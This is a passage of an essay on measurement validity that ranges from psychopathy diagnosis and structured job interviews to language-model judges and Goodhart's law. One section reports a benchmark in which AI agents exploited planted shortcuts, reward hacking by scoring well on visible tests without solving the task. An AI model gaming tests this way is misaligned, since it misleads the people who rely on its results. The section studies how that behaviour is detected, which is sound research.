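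DSM-III (1980) replaced the description with a list of behaviors for diagnosing antisocial personality disorder, including lying, stealing, truancy, traffic arrests and an inconsistent work record. *Psychopathy and the DSM* (Crego and Widiger, 2014) traces the controversy over how psychopathy relates to antisocial personality disorder through to DSM-5.

*Psychopathy and the DSM—IV Criteria for Antisocial Personality Disorder* (Hare, Hart and Harpur, 1991) attributes the case for the change to the researcher Lee Robins, who held that personality traits are hard to measure reliably and that people can agree more easily on what someone did than on why. For example, two clinicians can check whether a man was arrested, but they may never agree on whether he felt guilty. This argument resembles the case for coding manifest content.

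Under DSM-III-R, the 1987 revision, a clinician could diagnose antisocial personality disorder only if the patient was at least 18, had shown at least 3 of 12 conduct problems before age 15, and had shown at least 4 of 10 kinds of antisocial behavior as an adult. The behavior also couldn't have occurred only during schizophrenia or a manic episode. Two people could therefore get the same diagnosis without sharing any listed symptom.

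Robert Hare, a psychologist who had studied psychopathy in prisons for years, became the best-known critic of these criteria. In *Psychopathy and Antisocial Personality Disorder*, in the *Psychiatric Times*, he wrote that they had produced a category with "good reliability but dubious validity". Hare and colleagues pointed out that the criteria didn't explicitly include callousness, egocentricity, manipulativeness or lack of empathy, which clinicians had long considered central to psychopathy.

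They called this "construct drift" and thought it was unintended. The committee had tried to find observable signs of the old construct, and the signs then became the definition. Hare and colleagues describe the criteria as closed concepts, meaning that a clinician must choose from a fixed list of indicators and can't count better evidence outside it. A frightened, remorseful addict with a long record of theft might meet the criteria, while a man who coldly ruins his business partners without breaking a listed rule would not.

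So the category of antisocial personality disorder was both too narrow and too broad. In Messick's terms, it had both construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. In a Canadian study, about 75% of men in federal prisons met the criteria for the disorder, but Hare and colleagues estimated that only 25% to 30% of federal prisoners would count as psychopathic under criteria that included personality traits.

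The criteria can be reasonably defended, partly with Hare's own data. In *Diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder in two prison populations*, Hare (1983) found good agreement between the DSM-III diagnosis and assessments of psychopathy among 246 male inmates. The main exceptions were men who fitted the classic picture of psychopathy but had avoided early trouble with the law. Hare concluded that the criteria might still be useful for telling disorders apart in criminal populations. By contrast, *Rethinking the DSM III-R Diagnosis of Antisocial Personality Disorder* (1991) reviewed research models of the disorder and found them only modestly correlated with the manual's criteria.

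A defender could also say that persistent antisocial behavior is worth diagnosing in its own right. If that is the systematized concept, Adcock and Collier would not call the missing traits a measurement error. Confusion arises when a clinician or court reads the diagnosis as a finding of psychopathy.

The promised reliability was also harder to achieve in ordinary practice. The lists required so many decisions that some clinicians ignored them and judged patients against their own idea of a typical case. Clinicians who did follow the lists often had to rely on patients' own accounts of their childhood behavior, even though lying was one of the symptoms.

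### The Psychopathy Checklist

Hare's alternative was the Psychopathy Checklist, later revised as the PCL-R. Raters read the person's institutional files, conduct a semistructured interview and then score 20 items, such as callousness or a lack of remorse. Each item has a description of the trait and examples of behavior, and raters judge whether the trait applies (2), applies somewhat (1) or doesn't apply (0). Despite its name, the checklist works very differently from the yes-or-no lists in medical examinations.

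These are open concepts, because raters can count evidence that isn't among the examples. Raters infer what a person is like, but they use the same sources and follow detailed scoring instructions. Hare and colleagues report high agreement between trained raters on the total score. In early data from 331 people, a shorter 12-item version had an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores) of about 0.80 for a single rating. Robins was therefore too pessimistic about measuring traits, at least when raters have training, time and good records.

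If the inferred traits were only noise, adding them should have made predictions worse. Hare and colleagues cite two studies in which it didn't:

| People studied | Outcome | Psychopathy diagnosis | Antisocial personality diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 released federal offenders | Failure after release | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 169 male forensic patients | New violent offence | 0.56 | 0.26 |

The figures are correlations with the outcome. In the second study, 77% of the patients diagnosed as psychopaths committed another violent offence, compared with 21% of the rest. The first comparison is much closer, and a difference of 0.05 in a sample of 231 isn't strong evidence that either diagnosis predicts the outcome better.

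These results also don't show exactly what the personality traits contributed. The Checklist has items about an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle as well as items about personality, and past antisocial behavior predicts future antisocial behavior well. Hare and colleagues reply that the DSM criteria should benefit from this too, yet they predict less well.

Laboratory experiments give them better evidence about the construct. People with high Checklist scores processed emotional language abnormally and responded less to frightening imagery, as theories of psychopathy predict. Grouping the same people by antisocial personality disorder instead produced no significant effects. That doesn't prove the diagnosis was unrelated to these responses, especially since most prisoners meet its criteria, which leaves few without it for comparison. All three researchers also had an interest in the outcome,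 because their article proposed new DSM criteria based on Hare's instrument.

Agreement on the Checklist can be much lower in court. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2008) reviewed 43 trials in one American state that decided whether to keep sex offenders confined after their sentences. In 23 of them, experts for the opposing sides had scored the same person on the PCL-R. The intraclass correlation between the two sides' scores was only 0.39, and the differences usually favored the side that had hired the expert.

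Lawyers may be more likely to take a case to trial when the experts disagree, so these 23 cases can't show how well clinicians agree in general. Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Catherine Cormier answered the pessimists in *Research and Clinical Scoring of the Psychopathy Checklist Can Show Good Agreement* (2013). But in an experiment published the same year, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score identical files, and led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, which the selection of cases can't explain.

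The effect was larger on the PCL-R than on a risk scale made up mostly of facts from an offender's record. This is the best argument for behavioral criteria, since it is harder for an expert to slant a count of convictions than a rating of someone's capacity for remorse. A court may reasonably prefer a narrower measure if it expects the experts to take sides, even though the number of convictions isn't a measure of psychopathy.

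The psychologists Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke argued in 2010 that researchers had begun to treat Hare's Checklist (the PCL-R) as if it were psychopathy itself, and that criminal behavior isn't a central part of psychopathy. In their view, the Checklist has a milder form of the flaw Hare found in DSM-III.

### Structured job interviews

Hiring seems to have fared best of the three. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks each applicant whatever comes to mind and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks all applicants the same questions, usually based on an analysis of the job, and rates each answer on a scale.

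In practice, the word "structured" covers many combinations of components. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) examined descriptions of 104 interviews for 15 established components of structure and found about six in the average interview. Interviewers asked everyone the same questions in 74% of the interviews, rated each answer or used multiple scales in 71%, used rating scales with descriptions of good and poor answers in 66%, and limited follow-up questions in only 27%.

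Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimated the correlation between interview ratings and job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews predicted job performance better than any other selection method they examined, including tests of cognitive ability. The interview estimates combine a 2014 review by Allen Huffcutt and colleagues with an earlier one, McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues' *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (1994), which drew on 245 correlations from more than 86,000 people.

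| Review | Structured: observed | Structured: corrected | Unstructured: observed | Unstructured: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Huffcutt and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Combined | – | 0.42 | – | 0.19 |

Most of the correction is for unreliable performance ratings. Sackett and colleagues generally assumed these ratings had a reliability of 0.60, so they applied the attenuation formula by dividing the observed correlation by √0.60.

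Since then, the argument has mostly been about a different correction, for range restriction. Employers only learn how well someone works by hiring them. If they hire only applicants who interviewed well, interview scores will vary less among the people hired than among all applicants, and the correlation between interview scores and performance will look too small. To correct for this, a researcher has to know how much narrower the range became.

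McDaniel and colleagues knew how the spread of interview scores among employees compared with the spread among applicants for only 14 of their 245 correlations, but applied the average from those 14, 68%, to all of them. Sackett and colleagues object that many validation studies test current employees, whom the company hired by some other method. This usually narrows the range of interview scores only slightly. The spread among employees should be at least 90% of the spread among applicants, unless the other method correlates above 0.50 with the interview or the company hires fewer than one applicant in ten.

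The size of this correction can change which kind of interview looks better. *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) reanalyzed McDaniel and colleagues' data with the 68% figure and a newer formula that makes a larger correction when a measure is less reliable. It also adjusted for studies of structured interviews that seemed to be missing from the literature because of poor results. The estimated validity was 0.45 for structured interviews and 0.56 for unstructured ones, but the observed correlations, after the adjustment for missing studies, were only 0.20 and 0.19. Unstructured interviews therefore appear better almost entirely because the correction nearly triples their correlation.

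In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) object that Sackett and colleagues' reasoning is mainly conceptual and that such an important challenge needs empirical evidence. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) criticize what they take to be advice never to correct studies of current employees. Sackett's team replies in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that researchers should correct whenever they have the necessary information, but that reviews of many studies usually lack it.

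*A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) also cites direct evidence from a 1984 review, in which cognitive tests correlated 0.34 with performance among current employees but only 0.26 when employers had used the test to hire. This difference is expected if the range of scores narrows more when the test is used to hire. The evidence concerns tests, not interviews, but it makes applying one large correction to every study hard to defend. Structured interviews probably predict performance better, though the size of the advantage is uncertain.

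### Why structure helps interviewers

Structure makes interviewers more consistent, and greater reliability alone could explain some of the improvement. The reliability of interviews among all applicants is 0.71 for unstructured and 0.84 for structured ones, according to Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt. Reversing their correction gives about 0.37 and 0.65 among people already hired. If the two kinds of interview differed only in random error, the observed correlation for structured interviews should be √(0.65 / 0.37), or about 1.33, times that for unstructured ones.

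That is exactly the ratio in McDaniel and colleagues' data, 0.28 to 0.21, so structure seems to have removed noise there and changed nothing else. If so, an employer could get the same benefit by averaging several unstructured interviews. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that three or four would match one structured interview. In the 2014 review, however, the ratio was 0.36 to 0.13, or about 2.8. If that figure is right, interviewers must also be getting more relevant information from structured interviews.

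When one applicant is asked about angry customers and another about hobbies, the difference between their ratings partly reflects the questions. Levashina and colleagues explain that small talk at the start can also give interviewers an early impression that has nothing to do with the job. Asking everyone the same questions removes the first problem, and limiting small talk reduces the second. Neither change requires the employer to define a good employee more narrowly.

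Basing questions on an analysis of the job may even widen what the interviewer considers. An interviewer without set questions might never ask a prospective nurse about handing over patients at the end of a shift. Interviewers still have to judge the answers. A rating scale might say that in a good answer about an angry customer, the applicant found out what was wrong and solved it, but applicants can show this in many ways. If the employer told interviewers to award a point whenever an applicant said "I listened", they would agree more, but the interview would have the same problem as a civility codebook that consists of a list of insults.

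Agreement between interviewers can also be misleading. *Employment Interview Reliability*, which analyzed 125 coefficients covering more than 32,000 people, found an average reliability of 0.74 when interviewers sat on the same panel and 0.44 when they interviewed the applicant separately. Panel members hear the same answers, so their agreement doesn't show whether the applicant would have done as well on another day.

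Structured interviews also vary widely. Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews*, note that Sackett and colleagues' average of 0.42 comes with a spread of 0.24 in either direction. They suspect that speaking ability explains some of this variation. An excellent but dull tax accountant may lose out to a livelier, less capable one, however carefully the employer has written the rating scale.

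Supervisors may also favor lively talkers, which would make the interview look more valid than it is. Sackett, Berry and colleagues accept that supervisor ratings may leave out parts of job performance and that researchers know little about the ratings' construct validity. The correlations show that structured interviews predict supervisor ratings, which is useful to an employer but doesn't quite prove that the interviews identify the best workers.

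### Fixing the evidence or fixing the meaning

All these methods involve fixed rules, but the rules leave different decisions to the person judging:

| Method | What the rules fix | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| OSCE with global ratings | The tasks | How well the student did |
| OSCE with a yes-or-no checklist | The tasks and the actions that earn credit | Whether each action happened |
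| Antisocial personality disorder in DSM-III | The behaviors that count | Whether each behavior happened |
| Psychopathy Checklist | The traits and the sources of information | How far each trait applies |
| Structured interview | The questions and usually the rating scale | How good each answer is |

Giving everyone the same stations, files or questions standardizes the evidence, so judges agree more and the concept can stay as broad as before. Deciding in advance that only certain actions or behaviors count narrows the concept. This often raises agreement too, but it can exclude the experienced doctor who skips a question or the psychopath with no criminal record.

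The two overlap, because a choice of evidence can also leave out relevant content. An employer who never asks about teamwork will learn little about it, and a ban on follow-up questions may hide an applicant's best example. The break-even calculation still applies, since a small loss of content may be worth a large gain in reliability. It helps to check whether judges are allowed to count something relevant that the rules don't mention. Raters using the Psychopathy Checklist can do this, but clinicians applying the DSM-III criteria could not.

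A civility researcher can standardize the evidence coders see before changing the definition. Suppose the writer of the comment about immigrants later adds, "As I said, best left to those of us who belong here." A coder who sees only that sentence might call it civil, while one who has read the whole thread would probably call it uncivil. The researcher could add a rule about the word "belong", but it would miss comments that make the same point in other words. It would be better to show both coders the thread and ask them whom the writer wants to leave out of the decision.

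## Do language-model judges apply the whole concept or only its surface?

A newspaper that receives thousands of comments a day can't pay people to code them all, but it can use a language model. The LLM judge receives a prompt with the definition of civility, the decision rules, perhaps some examples, and the comment. It generates a label, sometimes with a short explanation. The prompt can be almost identical to the codebook that human coders use.

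The judge doesn't take part in the researcher's training sessions, so it can't learn the unwritten habits that coders develop together, but associations it learned from other text can fill gaps in the rules. If the codebook says only that disrespectful comments are uncivil, the judge may respond mainly to angry words or a negative tone. It could give the comment about immigrants the same "uncivil" label whether it detects the exclusion or flags nearly every critical comment that mentions immigrants.

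### Four kinds of agreement

A developer who calls a judge reliable may have compared its labels with any of four things:

| Compared with | What high agreement suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge's labels on another run | The labels aren't random | Mistakes the judge makes every time |
| Other models | The labels don't depend on one model's quirks | Mistakes the models share |
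| Trained coders | The judge applies the codebook as they do | Whatever the codebook leaves out |
| People who never saw the codebook | The labels match how those people understand the concept | How other groups understand it |

Only the comparisons with people are evidence of validity. Consistency still matters, because random error limits validity. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents that LLM judges are often inconsistent with themselves. But a developer can make a judge more consistent just by changing how the model samples its answers, which doesn't help it apply the full concept of civility.

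If the codebook is the list of insults, the first three comparisons could all show perfect agreement that the comment about immigrants is civil. The newspaper would discover the problem only by asking people who hadn't learned the list.

Readers have biases of their own, such as the party loyalty in Muddiman's experiments, so a researcher who uses them as the standard has to say which readers and why.

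### What an agreement figure can't diagnose

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that people who label data are measuring something, and should check validity as well as agreement. They reviewed 132 publications on the quality of annotation (another word for coding) and interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of problems, shown here with invented examples from a civility project:

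| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator doesn't follow the instructions | A tired coder overlooks an insult |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the label | The codebook doesn't mention sarcasm |
| Impossibility | The data don't contain enough information | The comment says only "Typical", and the coder can't see what it replies to |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on the annotator's values or beliefs | Coders differ on whether blunt criticism of a religion is disrespectful |
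| Identity | The annotator isn't the kind of person the project needs | A model answers in place of immigrant parents |

(Baden and colleagues used "ambiguity" for texts with too little information, which Harvey and colleagues call impossibility.)

A kappa of 0.40 could come from any of the first four, and each needs a different remedy. Retraining coders reduces error, but it doesn't help when nobody can interpret a comment without the thread. Project managers often misjudge the cause. In a study that Harvey and colleagues cite, managers blamed annotators for low agreement and refused to pay many of them, even though disagreement on that scale more likely came from the instructions or the data.

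When the problem is who the judges are, agreement may not fall at all. If the newspaper wants to know how immigrant parents feel about a comment and has five language models rate it, the ratings may agree perfectly even though none of them came from a parent.

To separate the sources of disagreement, Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label and having them label some items again later. A coder who gives the same answer a month later but still disagrees with a colleague probably reads the comment differently, while one who changes the answer may have made a mistake the first time. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large computational linguistics archive reported checking whether annotators gave the same answers again. Relabelling is also less informative for a model, which can repeat an answer simply because of its settings.

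One interviewee described how trying to get coders to agree had changed what a project measured. The team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, including references to a woman wanting sex. Because of constant interruptions, coders couldn't tell whether an exchange contained one reference or three, so the team switched to longer units of text. A reference repeated within an exchange then counted only once, although the interviewee thought repetition makes a stereotype more powerful.

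The five categories are a useful checklist, but Harvey and colleagues didn't test whether teams that use it produce better labels. All their interviewees were researchers based in North America, so their experience may not be typical of commercial annotation.

### When two judges agree and a person doesn't

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut. An agent that used the shortcut scored better on the visible test but badly on a hidden one. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labeled each run for reward hacking, which here meant submitting a solution that scored well without achieving what the task was for. They agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.87. A third model, GLM-5.2, agreed with each of them about as often or more often.

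The researchers also collected 31 human annotations, concentrating on difficult runs. After they removed the unclear cases, 25 remained, and the two judges agreed on 23 of them. The judges' shared label matched the human label on 18 of those 23 (78%).

We can't conclude that the judges are wrong on 22% of the runs they agree about, because the sample was small and unusually hard, and the human may have been wrong in some cases. Even for a random sample of 23, the 95% confidence interval for the judges' agreement with the human would run from about 58% to 90%. But if the human was right about any of the five runs where they disagreed with the judges, two models from different companies made the same mistake, and it was counted as a success in the agreement figure. Adding a third model would help only if it didn't make the same mistake.

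Agreement also varied widely between tasks, which the overall figure doesn't show. On two of the three tasks, the judges agreed on about 97% of runs, and the exploit was often visible in the agent's submitted code. On the third, the correct answers were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn from the data, and the judges had to decide whether a score above 50% was luck or came from fitting the visible test answers. Agreement fell to 86% and kappa to 0.52, with Claude flagging about 12% of the runs and GPT-5.4 flagging 21%. In all 41 runs that both flagged, the judges relied on the record of the agent's actions, not on anything plainly visible in its code.

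This looks much like the difference between manifest and latent content. But Prasad and colleagues had standardized the evidence, as a good clinical examination does. The judges knew from the prompt which shortcut each task contained, and they could see the hidden test scores, which bear directly on whether a solution works. Their high agreement on the first two tasks therefore doesn't mean that they relied on something superficial.

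### Comments with more than one reasonable label

Matching a single human label can also be the wrong goal. A careful reader may find both "civil" and "uncivil" reasonable for the same comment. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It resembles valid disagreement but can occur within one person. Researchers usually make each rater pick one label and then look for the judge that best reproduces those picks.

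Suppose 40% of readers pick "uncivil" for a comment and 60% pick "civil". Some of those who picked "civil" may have thought "uncivil" was reasonable too. If β is their share of the "civil" group, the share of all readers who accept "uncivil" is

0.40 + β × 0.60

The share of readers who could reasonably call the comment uncivil is 40% if β is 0 and 58% if β is 0.3. An editor who hides any comment that at least half of readers could reasonably call uncivil should keep this one in the first case and hide it in the second, even though the readers' picks are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, no one can use forced choices to recover the full set of labels people would accept unless the instructions specify what to do when several labels fit.

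Judges also differ in how they resolve such cases. When models rated the fluency of summaries, estimates of β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Two judges can therefore consider the same labels acceptable for a text but choose different ones, or choose the same label for different reasons.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges selected for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with the fuller ratings. An earlier version of the paper compared eight models, and the one that best matched human decisions about toxic text ranked second worst by the usual method.

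These results depend partly on assumptions. The researchers had people's forced choices but not the full sets of labels those people would have accepted, so they tried a range of values for β based on their estimates for the models, and humans may behave differently. The 31% is a worst case. When β was below about 0.2, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as the proposed one.

The simplest remedy is to add a third option for coders to use when both labels are reasonable. Like the rule "if in doubt, code as civil", this tells coders what to do with doubtful comments and may raise agreement. But it keeps those comments separate, so an editor can decide later whether to hide them.

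### Do explicit rules help?

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, by Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026), tests the effect of giving a language-model judge more of the codebook. Stigma, like incivility, can be polite, since it includes not only insults but also pity that treats people as helpless, or a refusal to let someone with a mental illness near one's family. Two psychology professors and two doctoral students coded 470 news excerpts and Reddit posts about six mental health conditions. They agreed in only 66% of cases on whether stigma was present. After they settled the rest by discussion, 87 texts were coded as stigmatizing.

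The researchers then gave four models prompts with different amounts of information. The table compares a prompt that included a definition and examples with one that also included the coders' rules for hard cases.

| Model | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules | Stigmatizing texts found without rules | Stigmatizing texts found with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 78.1% | 54.0% | 35.6% |
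| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.0% | 70.6% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.7% | 73.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.4% | 66.6% | 79.3% | 74.7% |

With the rules, every model was more accurate but found fewer of the stigmatizing texts. The models had been flagging too many texts, and the rules led them to flag fewer. Accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the texts weren't stigmatizing. A judge that answered "no stigma" every time would have been right in 81.5% of cases, more often than any model in the table.

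The errors suggest that the models relied partly on negative language. They tended to flag texts that discussed illness or risk without stigmatizing anyone, such as a question about whether cannabis could lead to schizophrenia. They also missed subtler stigma, such as someone dismissing ADHD as "an excuse". The outputs of standard classifiers for negative sentiment, toxicity and hate speech had no reliable association with the stigma labels.

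A smaller model showed more clearly how a judge can learn the wrong cues. The researchers trained it on an existing set of interviews in which a chatbot had asked people about a character with depression. It was 92% accurate on other interviews from that set but only 31% accurate on the news and Reddit texts. Testing it only on the interviews would have made it seem very good at recognizing stigma.

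But the models used more than surface cues. In a second task, they judged whether a text expressed stigma toward others, described someone's experience of it, or did both. The rules raised Gemini's accuracy from 55% to 81% and GPT-5.5's from 69% to 82%. Claude also improved, but DeepSeek got slightly worse. A clear rule can evidently help a model draw a distinction that doesn't depend on particular words.

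All these figures measure agreement with trained coders. Baes and colleagues note that they didn't include the perspectives of people with experience of mental illness, who might recognize forms of stigma that the codebook misses. A judge that identified those forms would get a lower agreement score.

### Which qualities can be split into parts?

Researchers can give the judge less to consider at a time instead of adding rules. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by language models. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, on the same three qualities. The table shows how closely the physicians agreed, with two figures for the sentence ratings because the researchers combined them in two ways.

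| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can usually check a medical claim by reading the sentence that contains it. Relevance is harder to judge this way because a sentence about side effects may make sense only as part of a longer explanation. To judge whether an answer communicates the risks, a physician also has to notice missing warnings, which can't be found by checking sentences one at a time.

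The improvement for correctness may be smaller than it looks. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which, like the index in Papacharissi's study, ignores how common each label is. All three sources of answers scored between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for correctness in the sentence-by-sentence ratings, so Cohen's kappa, which accounts for label frequency, could be much lower.

However, there is other evidence that splitting answers into sentences helped raters judge correctness. Answers written by physicians scored only 0.78 when physicians rated them whole, but 0.99 when they rated each sentence separately. These answers were shorter than the models' answers, so raters may have marked them down for lack of detail even when they were entirely true. If so, rating sentences separately removed an influence that was irrelevant to correctness. It could still miss a contradiction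 between two sentences that are each plausible.

Rating sentence by sentence helped the LLM judge less consistently than it helped the physicians. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with one another, but instructing it to judge each sentence sometimes raised its agreement with them and sometimes lowered it.

For civility, this suggests that a judge can look for insults sentence by sentence but needs the whole exchange to tell whether someone has ignored a question or is using courtesy to shut people out. "I wish them well" would be friendly by itself, but the sentence before it makes it condescending. A checklist of possible omissions might help with communicating risks, as Bologna and colleagues suggest, but would cover only the omissions its writers had thought of.

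### A judge whose labels affected readers

The best case for LLM judges in this literature comes from Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They wanted to rank a social media feed by something other than the likes and comments a post would get. They began with an established survey measure of anti-democratic attitudes, whose eight parts include animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties.

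The survey measures people's attitudes, so the researchers had to adapt it to posts. Using their codebook, coders rated how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers, on a scale from 1 to 3. For partisan animosity, they looked for name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post scored 1 if it had neither, 2 if it had one, and 3 if it had both. The eight ratings added up to a total between 8 and 24. Two coders rated 405 political Facebook posts with an alpha of 0.895.

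GPT-4 then received the same coding scheme as a set of prompts. Its totals correlated at 0.75 with the human coders' totals. Correlation is a less strict test than alpha, but it suits this purpose because sorting a feed depends only on the order of the posts.

The researchers also tested the scores in two experiments. In the first, they randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to different versions of a feed or to no feed. Moving the posts with high human-coded scores to the bottom reduced partisan animosity by 0.25 standard deviations compared with a feed ranked by engagement, and replacing those posts reduced it by 0.20. Neither change made people less engaged or less satisfied with the feed. The second experiment, with 558 people, used GPT-4's scores instead, and moving high-scoring posts down also reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations.

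The readers had never seen the codebook, so this is stronger evidence than another comparison with coders. It doesn't prove that the score fully captures anti-democratic attitudes, because using a score that detected only name-calling and outrage might reduce animosity just as much. A calm post arguing that the other party's supporters shouldn't be allowed to vote would get the lowest rating for partisan animosity, since it contains no insults or exaggeration. It should still get a higher total, because another part of the measure covers support for undemocratic practices.

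People spent only about seven minutes on the feed in the first experiment. Tiziano Piccardi, Jia and colleagues later tested the approach on people's own X feeds, in a study published in *Science* in 2025. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a language model identified posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity in the feeds of 1,256 people, and the researchers moved those posts up or down. Seeing fewer of them made people feel warmer toward the other party, and seeing more made them feel colder, by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale in each case. These effects were modest, but they show that the model identified something that affected readers outside a mock feed.

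## Why can a narrow measure do worse once it is rewarded?

A measure that describes behavior well can fail when people start to aim at it. In the experiments with reranked feeds, the researchers only rearranged what participants saw, so the people who wrote the posts had no reason to write differently. If X ranked every post that way, writers who wanted an audience would eventually learn what the ranking favored and could write to suit it.

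Suppose the newspaper codes comments for courteous phrases, such as "with respect" or "thank you for". A panel of readers finds 50 of 100 comments respectful. Of those 50, 40 contain a courteous phrase, compared with 10 of the other 50. The correlation between the phrase and the panel's verdict is 0.60, so the phrase is a crude but useful sign. The newspaper then starts moving comments with such phrases to the top of the page. Writers notice, and soon 45 of the 50 respectful comments have one, but so do 40 of the other 50. The correlation is now 0.14. Coders still agree as well as before, because the phrases are just as easy to spot.

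In this example, the phrase stopped separating respectful comments from the rest, although nobody became less respectful. A reward can also make the comments themselves worse, if a writer who has ten minutes works on the greeting instead of on the other person's argument.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when the authorities use it for control. People now usually quote a later, stronger form of Goodhart's law, that any measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. That exaggerates, and none of these statements explains which measures fail or how badly.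 Kerr (1995) comes closer to a mechanism in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, a management classic first published twenty years earlier. He argues that people find out what is rewarded and then do it, or pretend to, and often neglect everything else.

### Noise and distortion

Economists have studied this as a problem of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when some are easier to measure than others. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk comes from noise, the part of the score the worker can't control. Distortion is a mismatch between what raises the score and what the employer values.

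In a simple model, a commenter puts effort x into courteous wording and effort y into engaging with the other person's argument. The newspaper values both equally, so the value of a comment is x + y. The burden on the writer is (x² + y²) / 2, so each additional unit of either kind of effort adds more burden than the last. Net value, which is value minus burden, is highest when x = 1 and y = 1. The comment then has a value of 2, a burden of 1 and a net value of 1.

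Suppose the newspaper can measure courteous wording perfectly and pays b for each unit of it. The writer gains b × x and pays x² / 2 in effort, so the best choice is x = b. Engagement earns nothing, so y = 0. The payment only moves money from the newspaper to the writer, so it drops out of the total, and the net value is

b − b² / 2

This is highest at b = 1, where it equals 1/2. The newspaper can't do better with this measure, however reliably its coders apply it.

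Now suppose a reader rates the whole comment. The rating equals x + y plus a random error with variance s. Both kinds of effort now pay b, so the writer chooses x = y = b, which produces a value of 2b at a cost of b². But the writer's pay also depends on luck, and most people dislike that. In the standard model, someone with risk aversion r dislikes it as much as losing r × s × b² / 2. The net value is therefore

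2b − b² − r × s × b² / 2

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = 1 / (1 + rs/2), and putting that back into the formula gives a net value of

1 / (1 + rs/2)

With no noise, the broad rating has the full net value of 1. This falls to 0.67 at rs = 1, to 0.50 at rs = 2, where it equals the narrow measure's value, and to 0.25 at rs = 6. The broad rating is better whenever rs is below 2.

In the earlier break-even calculation with the attenuation formula, a reliable narrow code could also beat a noisy broad one, but that result depended on how closely the narrow code tracked civility in comments people had already written. That correlation doesn't matter here, because a writer who could separate courtesy from engagement would respond to the narrow reward by producing courtesy alone, even if the two had always gone together.

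Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in expressing distortion as the angle between two arrows. One arrow shows how much each kind of effort adds to the value, and the other shows how much it adds to the score. If they point the same way, there is no distortion. In the example, the value arrow points equally toward courtesy and engagement, while the score arrow for the narrow measure points only toward courtesy, so the angle is 45 degrees. When there is no noise, the share of the possible net value that the newspaper can obtain is the square of the angle's cosine, or 1/2 at 45 degrees.

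If the score gives engagement half the weight of courtesy, the share rises to 0.90. So the newspaper doesn't need exactly the right weights. It loses much more by leaving engagement out than by giving it too little weight.

### When one reward crowds out other work

The model so far is too kind to narrow rewards in one respect. It assumes that writers do nothing without pay, so paying for courtesy alone is still better than paying for nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that people often do some of each task anyway. Their main example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to give up curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed salary would be better. (In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her students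 the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.)

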